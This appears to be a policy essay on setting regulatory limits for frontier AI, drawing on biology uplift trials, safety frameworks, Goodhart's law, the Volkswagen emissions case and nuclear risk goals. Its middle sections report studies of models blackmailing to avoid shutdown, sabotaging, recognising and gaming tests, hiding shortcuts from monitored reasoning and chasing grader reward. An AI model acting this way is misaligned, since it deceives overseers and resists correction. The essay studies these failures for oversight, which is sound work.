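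Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, both using models from mid-2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

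The study's design has weaknesses. Only the 47 people who did the programming tasks were randomly assigned. The six sets of written questions were done by ten people without science backgrounds, who alternated between working with AI and without it. AI made no clear difference on one of the programming tasks, for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The study also reports that 89.6% of AI users had little difficulty with the models' safeguards, but this means only that they gave no sign of difficulty in what they wrote. That is weaker evidence than a deliberate test of how well the safeguards worked.

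For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks the participants worked independently in a laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The team registered its main measure in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI.

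Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. But more of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their success. Because only nine people completed the core tasks, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

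The two studies used similar models and got very different results. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that the best model of the time outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their scores on that test. Model help roughly tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but had a small and uncertain effect on their laboratory work. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to convey in text, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A regulator who had set a limit on benchmark scores in 2025 would probably have failed models that gave novices only modest practical help.

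That result should not be treated as lasting reassurance. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since models and users are both improving. The newest model in their trial dates from August 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei's remark, made in an online argument, is much weaker evidence than a registered trial, but it concerns a later year. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, when developers had already released newer models. Regulators could not run such a trial for every release. They would have to use scores from quick tests and check from time to time that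 the scores still predicted laboratory results.

### From help to an attempt, and from an attempt to harm

Testing a model cannot show how many people want to misuse it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse it had found on its own services, Anthropic concedes that evaluations give evidence of capability but cannot show that anyone would ever use that capability to develop biological weapons.

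The report's five biological cases are about as close as public evidence comes to the step from help to an attempt. In one, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In another, a reselling service gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. In his October statement, Amodei cites the report as evidence of "potential attempts" to misuse the models for bioweapons, which is a stronger description than most of the cases support. Research of this kind can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, and an outsider reading the conversations often cannot tell which is the aim. A scientist with no bad intentions could also cause an outbreak by accident.

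The cases also show why a limit on one company's model may not limit the harm. The reselling service began using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models did restrict the bird flu researcher to two of its weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical. But Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, so they largely didn't block two toxin projects by specialists studying new compounds. The classifiers could still have passed a safeguard evaluation that tested them against their stated purpose.

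Nobody has evidence on the last step toward catastrophic harm, from an attempt to its success, but there is some for lesser harms. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why. The whole chain is visible in cybercrime because attacks are frequent and victims notice them. One group using Claude broke into a software provider and took the data of roughly 200 of its customers.

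A calculation shows how much the unmeasured steps matter. Suppose that 100 people a year would try to start an epidemic without AI, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is then about 1%. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, the figure Hong and colleagues estimated for a single laboratory task, the risk becomes 1.4%. If the prospect of help also triples the number of people who try, it becomes 4.2%. Every input except the 1.4 is invented, but the number of people who try matters as much as anything a laboratory can measure, and a limit on a test result controls only how much help each person gets.

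### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Most leading developers have already published limits of a kind in safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company would do if a model reached them. Anthropic and OpenAI issued theirs in 2023, and more companies followed after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a framework should work. A company pairs a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a capability evaluation, with a measurable sign of control, such as a result on a safeguard evaluation. If a model reaches the danger threshold, its protections have to meet the matching control threshold, or the company pauses. Someone also has to show why that pairing keeps the risk acceptable, which requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

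Few frameworks come close to this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and the scores reflect what companies promise in these documents, which may differ from what they do. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can borrow committees and audits from other industries, but no other industry has a method for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

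In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because improved test results meant that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. This threshold would be incomplete as a performance standard. The tests measure only indirectly how much help such people receive, and the limit depends on the company's confidence, so another company with the same results could stay confident for longer. But crossing the threshold had a consequence, and Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to add protection.

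Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to two of the company's thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. METR had extensive private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.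 If evaluators with that much access cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, an inspector could not enforce it.

Crossing a capability threshold does not necessarily keep a model off the market. In August 2026, OpenAI classified its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but still planned to release it widely, according to Mowshowitz's weekly digest *AI #181*. Frameworks of this kind rely more heavily on safeguards as models become more capable.

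### How many dangerous models would pass

Even a good test makes mistakes, and the worst mistake for a regulator is a false pass, a result that clears a dangerous model. Its frequency depends on the accuracy of the test and on how common dangerous models are. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those and clears 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

- 100 are dangerous. The test catches 80 and passes 20.
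- 900 are safe. The test passes 855 and wrongly fails 45.

Altogether 875 models pass, and 20 of them, or 2.3%, are dangerous. In general, if d is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches and c the share of safe models that it clears, then the dangerous share of passing models is

d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)c].

The test is useful because it cuts the share of dangerous models from 10% to 2.3%. But if 20 models that passed are in service and the errors are independent, there is about a 37% chance that at least one is dangerous.

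These figures get worse as models become more capable, because a larger share of models have dangerous abilities and d rises. The test may also catch a smaller share of the dangerous models, for instance because a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. The table shows the share of passing models that are dangerous in each case, assuming the test still clears 95% of safe models.

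| Share of all models that are dangerous | Test catches 80% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 17.4% | 34.5% |

If half of all models were dangerous, the test would have to catch 97.8% of the dangerous ones to keep their share among models that pass at 2.3%. A second test would lower that share only if it caught dangerous models the first had missed. If it had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, the share in the original example would fall from 2.3% to about 0.5%.

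Capability evaluations also become less useful when models do well on all of them. A strict limit would then fail every frontier model, safe or not, and developers would need other evidence to argue for releasing one. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model already did well on most tests of its ability to work alone, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim.

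By August, Anthropic had a longer argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it would probably contain the harm from any misalignment it knew about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and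 relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

That favourable verdict should still make a regulator uncomfortable. The main reason for thinking the models safe was that they could not yet do enough damage, and every developer is working to make its models more capable. Once models can do enough damage, the case for their safety will have to rest on safeguard and behaviour evaluations, and the behaviour tests in particular are immature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

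### Validating a proxy when the outcome never occurs

Drug regulators accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a medicine will prevent strokes because researchers have measured both in the same patients. Nobody can make that comparison between AI test results and catastrophe, but researchers can check some of the steps that link the two. Four such checks would make a limit on test results much easier to defend.

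The most direct approach is to repeat the laboratory trial with successive generations of models. Hong and colleagues provide one data point, in which mid-2025 models had high benchmark scores but only a small effect on users' work. If later models scored higher and their users also completed more of the work, a regulator could begin to estimate how scores relate to practical help. If scores rose and completion did not, the benchmark would be measuring the wrong thing. The trials would have to be larger, or use tasks that more people can finish, because nine completions out of 153 are too few to reliably distinguish an effect from chance.

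Researchers could also measure what share of dangerous models a test catches by running it on models they know to be dangerous. They could remove a model's safeguards, or train it to hide an ability, and see whether testers who weren't told can detect the change. The arithmetic is the same as for any run without failures. To show with 95% confidence that the test catches at least 80% of such models, testers would have to catch 14 out of 14. For the 97.8% in the harder example, they would have to catch about 135 without a miss. That would be expensive but possible, unlike waiting for catastrophes. However, the planted models would contain only dangers that researchers had thought of.

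As a third check, the people who rely on a score should predict the result of each trial or release beforehand. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no detectable difference. Their error shows how unreliable expert intuition about this link was in 2025. A proxy that repeatedly led to correct predictions would deserve more trust than one that merely seemed reasonable.

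The last check is to compare test scores with lesser harms. Cybersecurity is the best place to do this because attacks are common enough to count. If models that scored higher on hacking tests were used in more damaging attacks, that would support a limit on the score. But differences in access and safeguards would complicate the comparison. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, where it had put stronger protections, and plenty on weaker ones. Someone who compared only scores and incidents might conclude that more capable models are safer. This check also wouldn't help much with biology, where small attacks are rare and a large one might come without smaller ones first.

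The best argument for using test results anyway is that a low score can be informative even when a high one is not. A model that cannot help a novice or an expert with a dangerous task will add little to the danger, however many people want to misuse it. A regulator who sets the limit well below the level of real concern can therefore use the test without knowing exactly how scores relate to harm, as long as the regulator is confident that serious danger requires the tested ability and that testers have tried hard enough to bring it out. Failing some safe models is also tolerable if failure leads to stronger safeguards instead of a ban. In the example with 1,000 models, using the test would place unnecessary safeguards on 45 safe models and prevent 80 dangerous ones from being released without stronger safeguards.

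This argument worked well for the models of 2025. Anthropic says its evaluations clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and has restricted their answers to many biological questions as a precaution. A capability limit would add nothing for those models, because the company already assumes they could exceed it. The regulator would have to set a minimum for the effort needed to defeat the restrictions instead.

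## What happens to an evaluation once passing it is required

Developers have so far run most of their tests for dangerous capabilities voluntarily, and have usually responded to a bad result by adding safeguards of their own choosing. If a licensing rule barred a model from sale until it passed, its developer would have a strong reason to improve the result in the easiest way available, which might not make the model any less dangerous.

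Goodhart's law holds that a statistic tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, compares AI evaluation to schools that teach to the test. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge and the legal limit is 40. Suppose also that removing the knowledge would cost the developer $5 million, while adjusting the model's answers to questions like those in the test would cost $200,000. As long as passing is optional, developers spend neither sum, and differences in score mostly reflect differences in knowledge. Once the limit applies, many models will score just under 40, mostly because their developers adjusted the answers.

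A developer can also pass by luck if it is allowed to retry. If a test misses one dangerous model in five, as in the earlier false-pass example, and its errors are independent, a developer that submits up to ten versions of a dangerous model has an 89% chance of getting one through (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The test would probably make similar errors on versions of the same model, so the real figure would be lower, but a rule that allows unlimited retries is still weaker than the accuracy of its test suggests.

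A required test can lose its value if the developer tunes the model to it or makes too little effort to bring out the model's abilities, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

### Tuning the model to the test

The clearest evidence on tuning comes from Anthropic's attempt to correct a known fault. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios, then ran three tests that gave it an opportunity to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

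Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of trials. Training on examples of an AI behaving well reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of that material reduced it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

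The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, a situation quite unlike the tests. This gave the same improvement on the tests with 28 times less data, and the model did better on the audit too. Someone who saw only the test scores could not have told which of the two models was better. The same problem occurred with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the tests, and it almost never committed blackmail in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

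Fixing whatever a test reveals is normal engineering, and nobody at Anthropic was trying to deceive a regulator, but a legal deadline would encourage the narrowest fix. New scenarios also keep revealing new faults. A year after the blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reported four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Tuning a model to a test is also getting easier. To find better safety methods, Anthropic has had Claude train other models, without human direction, to score better on public alignment benchmarks. The same method could be used to pass a required test.

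Tuning can happen by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means satisfying the automatic grader without properly doing the task. The penalty unintentionally applied to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

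This was a small run that was not used in any released model. A similar run without the accidental penalty showed no such fall in the telltale words, so the penalty was the likely cause. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. A regulatory limit on admitted shortcuts would encourage developers to introduce the same kind of penalty.

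### Testing with too little effort

A model passes a capability evaluation used as a safety limit by scoring low. This reverses the usual incentive, since companies normally want to show how much their models can do. A developer could get a low score by allowing the model few attempts, leaving out useful software or testing a version that refuses the questions. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a team with a launch date has little reason to keep looking for capabilities once the score is low enough.

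The evidence shows how much effort in testing matters, not that any company has deliberately held back. Angell and colleagues found that asking each question only once can miss most of the harmful answers that repeated sampling would reveal. The wording of a test can also matter a good deal. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, and found that a standard set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so a tester who used the standard questions could have ranked them wrongly.

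In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models were weak at complex deception, but added that it was not highly confident that its tests had brought these abilities out. No licence depended on that admission, and a company that had a product launch at stake would probably word the caveat more carefully or leave it out.

Developers know how to run more demanding tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company tested a variant with reduced safety training to measure the model's ability to run a covert influence campaign, so that refusals would not hide the ability. An outside tester cannot make such a variant of a closed model without the developer's help.

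### When the model recognises the test

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The lowest score was 0.76 and the highest, for Claude Opus 4.6, was 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model tested scored highest, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

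These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what models notice unprompted, because asking the question prompts the model to look for a test. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their study measured only recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave normally.

There is also some evidence about the newest models' behaviour. During automated audits, Anthropic's investigators examine its models' internal activity for signs that a model is treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 connects such signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the company gives little or no indication of whether the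 model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, and without that information nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious chance to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of trials. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than Claude Opus 5.5 across a set of such traps, but elsewhere it seemed to exploit weak graders about as often. If that holds up, the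 obvious traps are now much less useful as tests.

Other results are less alarming. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning in every condition, though a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on models' answers, and another in which strengthening models' awareness of being tested changed behaviour in different directions in different models. A model that thinks its situation is simulated may behave worse. This may have happened when Claude models broke into organisations' systems that their instructions had described as a simulation. So a regulator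 cannot assume that real behaviour is slightly worse than the test result and subtract a margin.

Capability evaluations are also vulnerable, since a model that recognises one could deliberately underperform. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

Training may produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training reinforces those that score well. A model could learn to do what its developers want or what it believes the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model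 on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, and the other described a grader that rewarded honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run. For an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, although the trend on other tasks was more uneven. This training run included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used, but they show how a good result on a behaviour evaluation could mislead. A model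 that does whatever it believes the grader rewards will pass any test whose purpose it can guess, and may behave quite differently when nobody is grading it.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars could also detect a test, although in their case engineers had written the software to do it. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software's inputs included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, for instance, the wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. Gasser and colleagues say the company adapted to the measurement regime instead of to the objective behind it.

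The regulators' own test would probably not have revealed this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads with portable gas analysers, and expected the cars to do well. In the 2014 results, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars. California's regulator retested the recalled cars and found that they still broke the limit. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and the company admitted what it had done.

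A week after its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test cars in any conditions that could occur in normal driving, which made its tests harder to predict. In 2017, the European Union began requiring new models to pass a road test as well as the laboratory one, a change it had been preparing before the scandal. Because road results vary with traffic, hills and weather, the EU initially allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road test.

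### Remedies and their costs

The closest equivalent of the EPA's response would be to keep the questions in AI tests secret. This would make it harder to tune models to the tests and prevent test material from entering training data by mistake, which OpenAI disclosed had happened with GPT-4. Secrecy creates a legal problem, though, because a developer could reasonably object to failing a test whose content it never saw. The regulator could publish the subject and pass mark but withhold the questions, as examiners do. It would still have to replace the questions regularly, since a developer that hosts its own model can read whatever testers send it. Replacing them makes results from different years harder to compare. A model can also recognize that it is being tested from the artificial way the questions are written, even if it has never seen them before.

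Outside testers help most against weak testing, because they gain nothing from a low score. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives. But independent audits are harder when models recognise tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know that it was being evaluated. Declining was honest, but a licensing law would need to specify what happens when an evaluator gives no verdict. Refusing a licence could block a launch because the model recognised the test, while granting one would exempt the models best at recognising tests from assessment.

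Checking models in real use comes closest to the road test. A regulator could open ordinary customer accounts and send requests through them, or have the developer search its records for misconduct. Sending requests costs little, but they have to look like a customer's. Researchers have tried to make them realistic by taking a real conversation and having the model under test rewrite the last few replies. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original still affected whether the conversation looked like a test, even after the model under test had rewritten the last nine messages. Searching records avoids this problem because the conversations are real, but it exposes users' private conversations to more people, depends on the developer's cooperation, and finds harm only after release. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of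 Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it.

Of these remedies, only internal examination would have been easier for Volkswagen's regulators than it is for an AI regulator, because they could look for a switch in the software. A neural network has no line of code labelled "test", but researchers can sometimes find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test. In an experiment that *A Calibrated Instrument* describes, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, although they knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model. The method of Højmark and colleagues can also reveal behaviour that a model hides in tests, by changing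 what the model believes about its grader. Both methods require access to the model's weights or the ability to retrain it, which developers guard closely. And if developers trained models to produce reassuring internal readings, those readings could become as unreliable as the written reasoning in Google's accident.

A regulator could also directly measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. It could run the same test with and without a line announcing that it is a test, as peralice did, and set a limit on the difference. This costs little and needs no special access. A small difference would be weak evidence that recognition has little effect, however, because a model that recognised the test without being told would behave the same way in both versions.

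All of these remedies work better for ordinary misconduct than for catastrophe. The engineers in West Virginia did not need Volkswagen's permission, and their analyser measured the same gas as the official test, so a single drive could show that a car that had passed in the laboratory was breaking the limit. Real use can also show that a model cheats at coding more than its tests suggested, but there is no comparable real-world test for a model that might help to cause an epidemic. Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation should expire unless someone confirms that it still measures what it was meant to. For catastrophic risk, that confirmation can only come from other proxies, such as laboratory trials and new audits. A regulator would therefore do well to keep some of these proxies out of the licensing decision and forbid developers from training on them, so that at least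 one measurement remains that nobody has a reason to beat.

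## Setting a limit on calculated risk instead of observed harm

Some regulators set numerical limits on accidents that are too rare to count. Because of the zero-failure bound, they can't check compliance by waiting to see whether accidents happen, so they calculate the risk instead. An analyst breaks the accident into steps, estimates the probability of each from whatever records exist, and combines the estimates. Nuclear and aviation regulators have done this for decades, and people who want a numerical limit for frontier AI often cite them as proof that one can work.

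### The nuclear safety goals

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the term. Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating how likely a reactor was to harm people, so regulators relied on cautious engineering rules. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC state its safety objectives explicitly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts the years of drafting that led to a policy statement in August 1986.

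The policy first sets two qualitative goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC then defined "significant" numerically. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

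Nobody could confirm risks that small by counting deaths near a plant, and even calculating them requires assumptions about wind, population and evacuation. The NRC therefore also uses limits on earlier stages of an accident, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls surrogate risk objectives.

| What the figure limits | Figure |
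|---|---|
| Prompt death in an accident, for an average person within a mile | 5 in 10 million per year |
| Death from cancer, for people within ten miles | 2 in a million per year |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Failure of the containment after core damage | 1 in 10 |

These figures are not fully consistent. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years and containment fails one time in ten, a large release occurs once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the guideline allows. In 1993, NRC staff gave up trying to define a "large release" after finding that any definition would make the one-in-a-million guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The goals cover deaths but omit other serious harms, such as contaminated land, and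 the commission did not change this even after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

### How analysts calculate the figure

According to NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), a probabilistic risk assessment answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The analyst starts with an event that disturbs the plant and follows each way it could develop. Here is one such sequence, with invented figures.

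1. The plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, a probability of 0.05 per year.
2. Two backup diesel generators should then start. Each fails one time in 50, so both fail one time in 2,500 if their failures are independent.
3. Operators fail to restore power before the core overheats one time in ten.

Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1, or 2 in a million per year. But the generators may share a fuel supply or sit in the same basement, where one flood could disable both. If one generator failure in ten disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.0023, and the result rises to about 12 in a million per year. The analyst repeats this for many sequences and adds up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. The analyst then estimates how often the containment would fail and how much radiation would reach people.

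The early steps are the easiest to estimate, because power cuts and generator failures are common enough to count. Later steps depend more on judgement, and results can vary widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, compares two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which have the same reactor design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, but after recalculation it was only twice as likely.

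The operating record of the world's commercial reactors provides a rough check on calculated risk. In about 20,000 reactor-years, at least five reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the NRC's benchmark. The comparison is loose, since the benchmark applies to American plants and a single tsunami caused three of the five cases. But it can show whether the calculations are wildly wrong, and no such check exists for AI catastrophe.

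### Where the number counts

The NRC uses the figures mainly to decide whether a new requirement is worthwhile. To impose a requirement on existing plants that goes beyond adequate protection, it must show a substantial gain in safety. Cutting the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial. But in 1990, although the plants in its sample did better than the health objectives, the commission decided not to make the figures licensing requirements because the calculations were still too uncertain.

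A plant that meets every numerical goal must still follow the NRC's rules on design, testing and operation, many of which are prescriptive. It also needs defence in depth, which is several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. The white paper calls this approach "risk-informed" and rejects a "risk-based" one, in which decisions would be based solely on the calculated risk.

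In 1987 the NRC's expert advisory committee proposed that staff use the safety goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not to judge individual plants. Staff would assess the regulations by calculating the risk at a sample of plants.

The newest US reactor rule still sets no figure for overall risk. Part 53 is an optional licensing route that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. *Part 53*, the NRC's summary of the rule, explains that applicants may use other systematic methods alongside or instead of probabilistic risk assessment, and that the rule drops the old "single failure criterion" on the loss of individual components. eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires "comprehensive risk metrics" and objectives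 acceptable to the NRC, but does not specify an acceptable level. Applicants may use the 1986 health objectives or propose their own. Defence in depth remains compulsory. The details may change, because the NRC's proposed revisions to its older reactor rules include conforming changes to Part 53.

Several commenters complained that applicants could not know in advance what would count as safe enough, and Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the final rule for the same reason. NRC (2026) replied to the commenters that no single requirement settles what is safe enough. Another commenter objected to the phrase "risk performance" because people measure performance but calculate risk. The NRC answered by citing its white paper, which allows "measurable (or calculable)" outcomes. On that definition, a limit on an AI developer's calculated risk could count as a performance standard.

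A limit on calculated risk would also have to meet the white paper's other conditions. The criteria must be objective, firms must be free to choose their methods, and missing a criterion must not in itself create an immediate danger. A reactor can usually meet the last condition because if one pump fails a test, there are others. A frontier AI developer can meet it by checking the risk before release and holding back a model that exceeds the limit. But if the developer discovers that a model exceeds the limit after publishing its weights, it cannot recall them.

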